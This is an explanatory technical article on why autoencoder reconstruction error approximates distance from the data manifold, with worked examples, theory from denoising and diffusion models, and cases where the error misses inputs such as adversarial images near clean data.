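# Autoencoder reconstruction error as a distance from the data manifold, and why it misses adversarial inputs close to clean data

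## Background: data manifolds, autoencoders and adversarial examples

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary data, such as images of handwritten digits, rebuilds new digits closely and most other inputs badly. Researchers in machine-learning security therefore use the reconstruction error, the difference between an input and its rebuilt copy, to estimate how far the input lies from ordinary ("clean") data, and they reject inputs whose error is large. They mainly want to catch adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier puts them in the wrong class.

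### Images as points

A digital image is a list of pixel values. The list fixes a point in a space with one dimension per value, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds and cats, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 dimensions. Experimenters often rescale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

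Almost none of the space of 784 pixel values holds recognisable images, and an image with all its values picked at random looks like television static. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats this as one of two textbook reasons for thinking that natural images fill only a thin part of pixel space. The other is that slightly changing an image's contrast or brightness gives a nearby point that is also an image, so images form connected sheets rather than isolated points. The sheets are also curved, since, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out, the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is not a natural image.

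Mathematicians call a smooth sheet of this kind a manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, treat it as a curve or surface generalised to any number of dimensions. Around each point on a manifold, a fixed number *k* of coordinates is enough to specify a position. For example, the Earth's surface sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it, so *k* is 2. We call *k* the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the surrounding space the ambient dimension. Close to any one point, a manifold looks like a flat sheet, called its tangent space. Tangent directions run along the sheet (north and east, on the Earth), and normal directions leave it at a right angle (up).

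The manifold assumption, also known as the manifold hypothesis, is that clean data lie on or near a manifold M whose intrinsic dimension is far below the ambient one. How far below is unsettled:

- Pope and colleagues worked from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, and got 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used.
- Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, got 66 to 152 for MNIST, depending on the digit. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns the score, meaning the direction in which the (slightly blurred) data become more probable fastest. Very near M the score points straight at M, so they counted the independent directions it took around a given image and subtracted that count from 784.
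- Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, compared both the distances and the angles between neighbouring images with simulated data of known dimension. They put the digit 7 at about 14 and the digit 3 at about 20, and CIFAR-10 birds anywhere from 16 to 34 according to the variant of the method.

The low dimension estimates are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the common nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the true dimension, and by more as that dimension rises. The disagreement matters less for detecting altered images than it might seem, because random steps mostly leave the manifold under either the low or the high estimates. If the manifold has 152 dimensions, an MNIST digit has 632 normal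 directions around it, and a step in a random direction puts on average 81% of its squared length into them, compared with 98% if the manifold has 13 dimensions. An attacker's steps are not random, so whether they also leave the manifold has to be tested empirically.

The assumption is still debated, as Schulte and Rügamer note. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown et al., 2022) found that several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions fit common image datasets better than a single manifold does. M can stand for the whole collection, which changes little in what follows. The assumption is also only that data lie on or near M, so a clean image need not lie exactly on it.

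### Distance and norms

The distance from an input x to the manifold is the distance to the nearest point of it:

d(x) = min ‖x − m‖, over all points m in M.

If M is a flat field and x is a drone above it, d(x) is the drone's altitude, however far it flies sideways. Wherever M is smooth and has no edge, the shortest line from x to M meets it at a right angle, so d(x) measures displacement normal to M and not movement along it. We can't compute d(x) for real images because we don't have M, only a finite sample of points on or near it, which is why researchers want a substitute.

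The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of differences into a single number that measures their overall size. The table applies the four commonly used norms to two changes to an MNIST digit.

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 784 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
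| L2 | ordinary straight-line length (root of the summed squares) | 2.8 | 1 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is the smaller of the two under L∞ and the larger under the other three norms. Calling a change "small" therefore means little without naming the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and they caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Below, d(x) is an L2 distance unless the text gives another norm.

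### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the input x into a code, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter, and the decoder turns the code back into an image r(x), the reconstruction. Training adjusts the parameters of both parts, a little at a time, to reduce a loss over N clean training images. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which up to a constant factor is

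loss = (1/N) · Σ ‖xᵢ − r(xᵢ)‖₂².

The formula contains no class labels or adversarial examples, so the defender needs only clean images and does not have to guess what an attacker will do.

An autoencoder with enough capacity could learn to copy every pixel. Its loss would be zero, but it would reproduce static as accurately as digits. Designers commonly prevent this with a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input. If the code for a 784-pixel image has 30 numbers, the decoder's possible outputs form a set of at most 30 dimensions, and training moves that set towards the clean images, since nothing else lowers the loss. Another option is a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to recover clean images from noisy copies. Its code can be wide because copying the input no longer gives a low loss.

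The reconstruction error of an input is

E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖,

in whatever norm the designer picks. On clean images it is small but never exactly zero, because a real image always has some detail (an odd pen stroke, grain in a photograph) that the autoencoder does not reproduce. This leftover is the clean residual. It differs from one clean image to the next, and any detector based on E(x) has to tolerate that spread.

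### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier errs where a person would not. The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the clean one. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The classifier, which had labelled the original a panda, labelled the altered version a gibbon with high confidence.

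Goodfellow and colleagues explain why small changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's output. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Real classifiers are not linear, but they argue that these classifiers behave linearly enough over short distances for the same attack to work.

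Four attacks recur in the experiments on reconstruction error. All four use gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error.

- The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, takes one step: it moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- The iterative gradient method repeats that step several times at a smaller size, and after each step clips the image so that it stays within ε of the original.
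- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed to measure how fragile a classifier is, approximates the classifier by a linear one, steps towards the nearest decision boundary (the border between two classes), and repeats until the image crosses. The perturbations tend to be small.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the δ that minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f falls as a wrong class overtakes the right one and the constant c balances the two aims. Its confidence setting κ fixes how far ahead the wrong class must get before f stops falling.

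The setting κ affects how far an adversarial image lies from its clean original. At κ = 0 the attack can stop just across the decision boundary, so the perturbation can be very small. At higher values the classifier is wrong by a wider margin, but the perturbation is usually larger.

Meng and Chen (2017) define adversarial examples more narrowly in *MagNet*, the defence that made reconstruction error a standard detector to test against. They exclude naturally occurring inputs, and since they take natural inputs to form the manifold, every adversarial example lies off it by their definition. The broader definition used here allows adversarial examples to lie on or off the manifold.

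### What the attacker knows

A detector's results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker does not know the detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. A grey-box attacker knows the detector's design, and perhaps its training data, but not its trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters, and can search for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector at once.

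Papers use "black-box" in different senses. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), a black-box attacker can only observe the outputs of the model under attack. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, by Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), uses the term in much the same way. Meng and Chen use "blackbox" for an attacker who knows the classifier completely and lacks only the parameters of the defence. In their blackbox tests, they simulated an oblivious attacker by running standard attacks on the classifier as if there were no defence. A reader who took "blackbox" in the usual sense would underestimate the attacker's access to the classifier, and might also miss that the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

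### Scoring a detector

To turn the reconstruction error E(x) into a decision, the designer sets a threshold, and the detector rejects every input whose error exceeds it. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects.

For example, five clean images might have reconstruction errors of 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 and 4.1, and five adversarial ones might have errors of 2.6, 3.0, 3.8, 4.5 and 5.2. A threshold of 3.5 rejects one clean image and three adversarial ones, for a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 60%. Raising the threshold to 4.2 eliminates the false positives but lowers the true positive rate to 40%. No threshold separates the two groups, because their errors overlap.

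The AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the adversarial image has the higher error in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.76. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. A service that handles millions of clean images cannot reject a fifth of them, so it needs a high true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower.

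The idea is to train an autoencoder only on clean inputs, use its reconstruction error E(x) as a proxy for the unknown distance d(x) from the data manifold, and reject inputs with a large error. This method is known to miss adversarial inputs close to the data. A small perturbation may raise the error by less than the error already varies among clean images, so a threshold high enough to accept the clean images also accepts the adversarial one.

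## Why reconstruction error can approximate distance from clean data

The reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder is exactly the distance from the input to a flat subspace fitted to the clean data. Image manifolds are curved, so they require nonlinear autoencoders, whose error only approximates the distance d(x), and only if the network handles clean and unfamiliar inputs in certain ways. The approximation is still useful because M is unknown and, as Bauer (2026) points out in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, computing d(x) would also require searching for the nearest point of M. An autoencoder replaces that search with one pass through a network.

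### The linear case

A linear autoencoder multiplies the input x, a list of n pixel values, by a matrix B to get a code of k numbers. It then multiplies the code by a matrix A to get the reconstruction, r(x) = ABx. (We assume the average training image has already been subtracted from every input.) Every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the k columns of A, so all reconstructions lie in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions.

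For any subspace the decoder spans, the output that minimises the squared error for x is the point in the subspace nearest to x. The map from x to this point is called orthogonal projection, because the line between them meets the subspace at a right angle. The total squared distance from the training inputs to the subspace is smallest when the decoder spans the principal subspace, which is spanned by the k directions of greatest variation in the training data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this subspace.

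Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the loss has no other minimum. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss still decreases in some direction, so training cannot settle in a worse minimum. The product AB is unique, but the matrices A and B are not, because the encoder can mix the code numbers in any reversible way if the decoder undoes the mixing. Bourlard and Kamp had analysed the same kind of network a year earlier. Baldi and Hornik also concluded that the distortion of an input outside the training set is exactly its distance to the principal subspace.

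If the decoder stayed linear, applying a nonlinear function to the code would not lower the loss further. The outputs would still lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and the training data's projections onto the principal subspace are already as close to the data as such outputs can get.

For example, suppose the clean data lie on the line y = x in a plane, and the code is a single number. The autoencoder projects onto the line by replacing both coordinates with their average:

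- The input (3, 1) becomes (2, 2).
- The difference is (1, −1), so E = √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41.
- The distance from (3, 1) to the line is also √2.

The input (13, 11) has the same error because its reconstruction also shifts along the line, to (12, 12). Bouman and Heskes (2025) use the same diagonal dataset in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* and stress that the error measures distance to the whole line, however short the stretch that the data occupy.

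Baldi and Hornik's proof requires the training data to vary at least slightly in every direction. If the data lie exactly on the line, a map that copies the first coordinate twice also reconstructs every clean point perfectly. But it sends (3, 1) to (3, 3), an error of 2, compared with 1.41 for the orthogonal projection. Perfect reconstruction of clean data therefore does not determine what an autoencoder does with other inputs. If the points scatter slightly and evenly around the line, only the orthogonal projection minimises the loss. The minimum loss then equals the total variance in the directions that the code leaves out, which is the clean residual in its simplest form.

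### A two-sided bound for curved manifolds

A nonlinear decoder's outputs can follow a curved manifold M. When they do, we can bound the reconstruction error above and below without knowing anything else about the network.

The lower bound needs one condition, that every output r(x) lies on M. Since d(x) is the distance to the nearest point of M, no other point of M can be closer:

E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖ ≥ d(x).

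For the upper bound, suppose also that r leaves every point of M unchanged, and that it stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that ‖r(a) − r(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for any inputs a and b. Mathematicians call the smallest such L the Lipschitz constant of r. Let m be the point of M nearest to x. A detour through m cannot be shorter than the direct route from x to r(x), so

E(x) ≤ ‖x − m‖ + ‖m − r(x)‖.

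The first term is d(x). In the second we can write r(m) for m, because r leaves m unchanged, and ‖r(m) − r(x)‖ is at most L‖m − x‖ = L · d(x). Together,

d(x) ≤ E(x) ≤ (1 + L) · d(x).

An input far from M therefore has a large error, and an input on M has none. In the line example, the map that copies the first coordinate has L = √2, so the error of (3, 1) must lie between 1.41 and 3.41, and its actual value is 2. For orthogonal projection, L is 1 and the error equals d(x), so the upper bound is twice the actual error.

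*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) explains that the factor L cannot be below 1, because an autoencoder that reproduces M exactly must preserve small movements along M and so cannot shrink all distances. For a curved manifold, L must exceed 1 somewhere. Suppose that r leaves two images a and b unchanged and never increases a distance. It must then send their midpoint to a point within ‖a − b‖/2 of both, and the only such point is the midpoint itself. The autoencoder would therefore reproduce the average of any two clean images perfectly, even though the average of two photographs is not a natural image. Consistent with this, the paper reports that existing methods for training nonlinear networks with L held to 1 reconstructed data no better than PCA. The harm from a larger L is limited because the argument uses L only between x and its nearest point m, so stretching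 elsewhere does not affect the bound.

Real autoencoders meet neither condition exactly. Suppose that outputs can lie up to α away from M, and that points of M have a reconstruction error of up to β. The same two arguments then give

d(x) − α ≤ E(x) ≤ (1 + L) · d(x) + β.

With α = 1, β = 2 and L = 1.5, an input at distance 10 has an error between 9 and 27, well above the upper bound of 2 for points of M. An input at distance 1 has an error between 0 and 4.5, which overlaps with the range for clean inputs. The error is therefore informative about distances that are large compared with α and β, but much less informative about small ones.

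### How training produces such a map

*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) attributes the useful behaviour to two opposing pressures. To reconstruct neighbouring clean images accurately, the autoencoder has to give them different outputs, so its reconstruction function r must respond to movement along the manifold. Another part of the design pushes r towards being constant. This adds the least reconstruction error in directions perpendicular to the manifold, where clean data hardly vary. PCA is the limiting case, in which r fully preserves movement in the principal directions and ignores movement perpendicular to them.

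One source of the second pressure is the noise in a denoising autoencoder, and a short calculation shows how it works. Take a single direction in which clean data vary around zero with variance v. Add noise of variance σ² to the input, and suppose that the autoencoder multiplies displacements in this direction by a gain g. A clean displacement s with noise e becomes g(s + e), and the average squared difference from s is

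(1 − g)² · v + g² · σ².

The first term penalises the loss of real variation and the second penalises the noise that gets through. Their sum is smallest at

g = v / (v + σ²).

Suppose clean data have a standard deviation of 5 along the manifold and 0.1 across it, and the noise has σ = 1. The best gain is 25/26 = 0.96 along the manifold and 0.01/1.01 = 0.01 across it. The autoencoder therefore keeps nearly all movement along the manifold and removes nearly all displacement from it, even though its training data do not label the two directions.

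A contractive autoencoder gets a similar result without noise. Its loss has an added penalty on the squared size of r's derivatives, meaning how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. For the single direction above, a penalty of weight σ² gives the same formula for g. Alain and Bengio proved that the two losses also agree for nonlinear autoencoders, up to terms that are negligible for small σ, if the penalty covers the whole map from input to output. (Earlier contractive autoencoders penalised only the encoder.)

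With a bottleneck code of k numbers, r can respond to at most k independent directions around any input. If M also has k dimensions, accurate reconstruction uses all of them for movement along M, so r does not respond to the other n − k directions. Those directions need not be at right angles to M. For example, if M is the line y = x, the map (x, y) → (x, x) has a one-number code and does not respond to vertical movement, but the normal to M is diagonal. Designers also do not know the dimension of M, and a code longer than necessary lets r respond to some displacements away from M.

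Bauer objects more broadly that an anomaly detector needs r(x) = x to hold on M and nowhere else, but ordinary training only rewards good reconstruction of clean samples and leaves r largely unconstrained elsewhere. He argues that neither a narrow bottleneck nor a penalty on derivatives is enough to stop an autoencoder from copying inputs off M almost perfectly, and says researchers have often observed this in image tasks. His argument is consistent with the bound above, whose lower half depends entirely on the outputs staying near M.

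Bauer's remedy is to paste foreign textures over random regions of clean images, such as photographs of factory products, and train the network to restore the originals. Given enough capacity, the best such network keeps the undamaged pixels unchanged and replaces the damaged ones with the average of what clean images would have there. He compares this map to an ideal projection onto the clean image that differs from x in the fewest pixels, which is the nearest in L0 distance. Which distance the error approximates therefore depends partly on the damage used in training. It tends towards the number of altered pixels with localised damage and towards the L2 distance with faint Gaussian noise over the whole image.

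### Reconstruction error and the score

For denoising autoencoders there is a formula for the ideal reconstruction. Let p be the probability density of clean data, and let the training noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Under the squared loss, the best output for x is the average of all the clean images that noise could have turned into x, weighted by how probable each one is. If clean images are more common on one side of x, the average shifts to that side. Alain and Bengio proved that for small σ

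r(x) − x ≈ σ² · ∇log p(x),

where ∇log p(x) is the score, whose length is the steepness of the rise in log-density. They proved the same for autoencoders with the contractive penalty.

The displacement r(x) − x therefore points towards more probable inputs, and the reconstruction error is approximately σ² times the length of the score. They warn that a small error need not mean that x is probable, because the error measures the slope of the log-density rather than its height.

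They first tested the formula in one dimension, where they could compute the best reconstruction function on a grid of 1,000 points. As σ fell from 1.00 to 0.06, the estimated score approached the true one. They then trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with noise of σ = 0.01. The displacements pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral and were close to zero on it. The second test is more an illustration than a measurement, because they trained the model several times and picked the two best-looking results.

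The proof assumes unlimited network capacity, unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that σ shrinks towards zero while p stays fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the manifold assumption, because data on an infinitely thin sheet have no density in pixel space, and if the sheet has finite thickness, the noise must be small compared with that thickness.

A flat manifold shows what happens when it is not. Suppose clean data scatter around a flat sheet with a Gaussian spread of standard deviation τ in each normal direction, and let x lie at height h above the centre of the sheet. The variance v across the sheet is τ², so the ideal autoencoder keeps a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the height and removes the rest:

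displacement = h · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The log-density has a slope of h/τ² here, so the small-noise formula gives h · σ²/τ² instead. When σ is a tenth of τ, the formula gives 0.0100h, close to the true displacement of 0.0099h. When σ equals τ, the formula gives h, twice the true displacement. When σ is ten times τ, the formula gives 100h, but the true displacement is 0.99h. The error is therefore nearly equal to the distance only when the noise is much larger than the thickness, which is where the small-noise formula fails.

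An older result, the Tweedie–Miyasawa identity, covers both cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, state it as

r(x) = x + σ² · ∇log p_σ(x),

where p_σ is the clean density after blurring by the same noise. It holds exactly for the ideal denoiser at every noise level. Blurring raises the variance across the sheet from τ² to τ² + σ², which gives the displacement above without any approximation.

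More noise is not always better, because the autoencoder also pulls inputs along the sheet, towards the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues show that for Gaussian data on a flat subspace, the ideal denoiser outputs a compromise between the exact projection, which is the point nearest to the input, and points more typical of the data. The table uses the earlier spreads of 0.1 across the sheet and 5 along it. The input lies 1 above the centre of the sheet and 10 along it from the middle of the data, so its distance from the sheet is 1.

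| Training noise σ | Share of the height removed | Displacement along the sheet | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 99.96% | 5.00 | 5.10 |

The reconstruction error is close to the true distance when σ is much larger than the thickness of the sheet and much smaller than the spread of data along it. At σ = 5, nearly all of the error comes from the input's position along the sheet.

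A designer could compensate for an error that is only a small fraction of the distance by lowering the threshold if that fraction were the same for every input, but it depends on the thickness. With σ = 0.1, the autoencoder removes half of a displacement in a direction where τ is 0.1, and only a tenth of it where τ is 0.3. Two inputs equally far from the sheet can therefore have errors that differ by a factor of five, so the error is not a plain distance. The larger error belongs to the input displaced in the direction where clean data vary less, which is arguably the input a detector should flag.

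### Denoising as approximate projection

Since 2023, theorists working on diffusion models have extended the flat case to curved manifolds. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in steps using a denoiser, which usually takes the noise level σ as a second input. The results apply to reconstruction error because a denoiser's output can serve as the reconstruction r(x).

Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, compare this output with the projection of x, meaning the nearest point of M. They call a denoiser an approximate projection if

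‖r(x) − projection of x‖ ≤ η · d(x)

for some constant η below 1. The reconstruction error is then within a fraction η of the distance:

(1 − η) · d(x) ≤ E(x) ≤ (1 + η) · d(x).

If η is 0.1, for example, the error is within 10% of d(x). Gaussian noise moves an image of n pixel values by a distance of about σ√n, and the condition has to hold only when σ√n is within a constant factor of d(x). For MNIST, √n = √784 = 28, so an image 2.8 away from the manifold calls for σ of about 0.1. A generator can meet this requirement because the amount of noise remaining at each step is roughly known. A detector would need a rough estimate of d(x) to choose σ before measuring the distance.

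For small noise, their argument relies on random noise being mostly normal to the manifold. A purely normal displacement that is not too long does not change the nearest point on the manifold, so recovering the original image is nearly the same as finding that point. They show that the original image and the nearest point differ by at most about √(k/n) times the distance to the manifold, up to a constant factor. For MNIST, √(k/n) is 0.13 if the manifold has 13 dimensions and 0.44 if it has 152, so the bound depends substantially on which of the disputed dimension estimates is used. When the noise is very large compared with the spread of the dataset, any average of clean images approximates the nearest point well enough, because all clean images lie in nearly the same direction from x.

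Between those extremes, the argument can fail if x lies midway between two clean images. Permenter and Yuan checked how often this happens by computing the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 and comparing its output with the nearest image in the dataset. Along 10,000 runs of a standard image generator, the difference stayed small relative to x's distance from that image. This is good evidence that the argument holds for inputs a generator passes through, but an attacker can deliberately search for exceptions.

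These results for curved manifolds require x to have exactly one nearest point on M. The reach of a manifold is the largest distance within which every input has a single nearest point. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, since its centre is equally far from every point on it. Two parallel sheets have a reach of half the gap between them.

Within the reach, the ideal denoiser converges to the projection as the noise shrinks. Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues proved this in *Landing with the Score* (2025) for data that lie exactly on a smooth manifold of finite extent with no edge, and cover all of it with a smoothly varying density. For small σ, the denoiser's output is at most K · σ · |log σ|³ from the nearest point, where K depends on the manifold, the density and how close x's distance from M may come to the reach. They also showed that the denoiser's derivatives converge to those of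 the projection, so on the manifold itself the denoiser preserves small movements along M and cancels those across it. Zhang and colleagues tightened the bound to C · σ · |log σ| under somewhat weaker smoothness conditions. For convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, they obtained C · σ for every input and noise level, because an input has only one nearest point on a convex set however far away it is.

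These bounds also limit the gap between E(x) and d(x), since the two cannot differ by more than the distance between r(x) and the nearest point. For clean data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, we can calculate the ideal denoiser directly. With σ = 0.1, the errors are as follows:

| Position of the input | Distance from the circle | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| On the circle | 0 | 0.005 |
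| 0.2 outside | 0.2 | 0.204 |
| 0.2 inside | 0.2 | 0.194 |
| 0.1 from the centre | 0.9 | 0.849 |
| At the centre | 1 | 0 |

The error tracks the distance closely until the input is almost at the centre, where the denoiser outputs the average of the whole circle, which is the centre.

The constants K and C and the reach are unknown for images, so the theorems do not give a numerical guarantee for any real detector. They also describe the ideal denoiser, and a trained one adds its own error. Kharitenko and colleagues assume that this error is small everywhere near the manifold, which they acknowledge is a rather strong assumption. It is hardest to satisfy at distances that the training noise rarely produces. An autoencoder trained on MNIST with σ = 0.1 is trained almost entirely on images about 2.8 from their originals. Alain and Bengio noted that with too little training noise, a denoising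 autoencoder has no examples further from the manifold to learn from and can behave strangely there. In one of their spiral experiments, the displacements were correct near the spiral but wrong further away.

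## Where the error and the true distance disagree

The reconstruction error can be much smaller or much larger than the true distance d(x). It is too small when the autoencoder copies an input that lies far from all clean data, which happens even with an ideal denoiser. It is too large when the autoencoder distorts an input that lies very close to clean data.

### The point between two clusters

Suppose that inputs are single numbers and that clean data take only two values, −a and +a, equally often. The ideal denoiser again outputs a weighted average of the clean values. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the weight of +a is exp(2ax/σ²) times the weight of −a, which gives

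r(x) = a · tanh(ax/σ²).

tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape and equals 0 at 0. At the midpoint, x = 0, the two weights are equal and r(0) = 0, so the error is zero even though the nearest clean value is a distance a away. The table gives the error for a = 1 at three noise levels.

| Input x | Distance to clean data | Error, σ = 0.1 | Error, σ = 0.5 | Error, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
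| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

With little noise, the error is misleading only in a narrow gap around the midpoint, but with σ = 0.5 it is misleading over much of the space between the clusters. With σ = 2, the clean values have larger errors than any value between them.

Low noise helps a trained network less than the table suggests. At σ = 0.1 the midpoint is ten standard deviations from either cluster, so training almost never produces an input there, and the output depends on the form of the network. In one dimension, more training cannot remove the problem. A network that pulls nearby inputs towards each cluster moves inputs between the clusters left near −a and right near +a. Its output varies continuously, so the displacement, and therefore the reconstruction error, must be zero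 at some point between the clusters.

Alain and Bengio used this behaviour to reject an earlier interpretation by Ranzato and colleagues (2008), who had treated reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity that is low where data are probable and high elsewhere. The error instead follows the slope of the energy, so it vanishes at the energy's maxima as well as its minima. At low noise, the midpoint is a maximum. In Alain and Bengio's spiral experiment, the error was also small halfway between neighbouring arms. The size of the error at an input cannot distinguish clean data from a maximum, but the displacements around the input could, because they point towards clean data and away from a maximum.

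### Perfect reconstruction beyond the data

Bouman and Heskes showed that the error can also be zero outside the range of the data. They started with linear autoencoders, which when optimal leave every point of the principal subspace unchanged. They projected a training input at the outer edge of the dataset onto this subspace, then added a vector c that lies in the subspace and points away from the data. The result still lies in the subspace, so its error is zero. Its squared distance from the original training input is at least ‖c‖², and its distances from the other training inputs also grow as c gets longer. So for any chosen distance, a long enough c gives an input with zero error that is further than that from all the data.

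In the earlier line example, with clean data only between (0, 0) and (10, 10), the input (1000, 1000) has zero error even though it is 1,400 away from the nearest clean data. Adding constants in each layer does not fix this, because their best values only subtract the dataset's mean and add it back. The problem is milder for images because pixel values are bounded, so no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart.

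Bouman and Heskes then trained small nonlinear autoencoders on points in a plane, where they could map the error everywhere. The data formed one round cluster, two round clusters or a noisy parabola, and the autoencoders compressed each point to a single number.

Most of these networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the data formed one cluster, the network reconstructed a region far outside it almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself. Such regions were even larger when the data formed a parabola. Bouman and Heskes explain that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network becomes a linear map there and, like a linear autoencoder, can reconstruct points far from the data. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed an area between them well.

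Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so a network made of them cannot continue a line indefinitely. With one cluster, the low-error region ended near the outermost data points. With two clusters, points in a strip between them still had lower errors than many, but not all, clean points. Deep networks of sigmoid units are also hard to train because the gradients shrink from layer to layer.

For their image test, they trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. To look for failures, they decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image through the autoencoder and measured its error. The code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the area that the training digits occupied, produced an image with an error of 0.014. The lowest error of any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times higher. The image shared some features with the training digits but did not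 resemble any of them. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022. The lowest error among its training digits was 1.61.

Part of this gap arises because the images came from the decoder. Two numbers cannot record every stroke of a real digit, so real digits have a large clean residual, whereas a decoded image contains only detail that the decoder can produce. Some low-error images were also legitimate, such as the diagonal 1s in one region at the edge of the 1s. Still, any threshold that accepts even one training digit also accepts the constructed anomaly. The decoder can produce images that are not on M, so the lower half of the two-sided bound fails.

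Whether the failure was easy to find depended on the random seed that set the network's initial parameters and on which digits were chosen as normal. In some runs, a low-error region disappeared in one epoch (one pass through the training data) and reappeared in the next. The paper does not report how often the failure occurred. It warns that a designer with only clean data cannot tell whether a given network will fail, and recommends searching each trained network for inputs that trigger the failure. A grid search is enough for two-number codes, but longer codes need a gradient-based search.

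Real digits from other classes are easier to detect than constructed images. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reproduced the autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s and tested it on the other seven digits. The autoencoder had an AUC of 0.866, or 0.893 with a code of nine numbers. In their per-digit analysis, errors were large for 8s and small for 1s.

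One explanation for the difference is that clean data can form several separate groups. Suppose the data lie on the two axes of a plane. A linear map that leaves both axes unchanged leaves the whole plane unchanged, because every point is the sum of a point on each axis. The input (1, 1) therefore has zero error, although it is a distance of 1 from either axis. A nonlinear network can in principle reproduce only the axes, but training on clean data does not require it to. Yamaç and colleagues believe that the digit 1 similarly mixes features of 4s, 5s and 7s.

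### Is the autoencoder just copying its input?

A competing explanation is that the autoencoder learns an identity shortcut, meaning it approximately copies every input, clean or not. Bouman and Heskes attribute this idea to You and colleagues (2022), Lu and colleagues (2023) and Bercea and colleagues (2023). They also cite a rebuttal by Cai and colleagues (2024), who showed that a short enough code prevents the shortcut. In the MNIST experiment, a network with a two-number code, which cannot copy arbitrary images, still reproduced the anomalies almost perfectly, so the failure can occur even if a short code rules out the shortcut.

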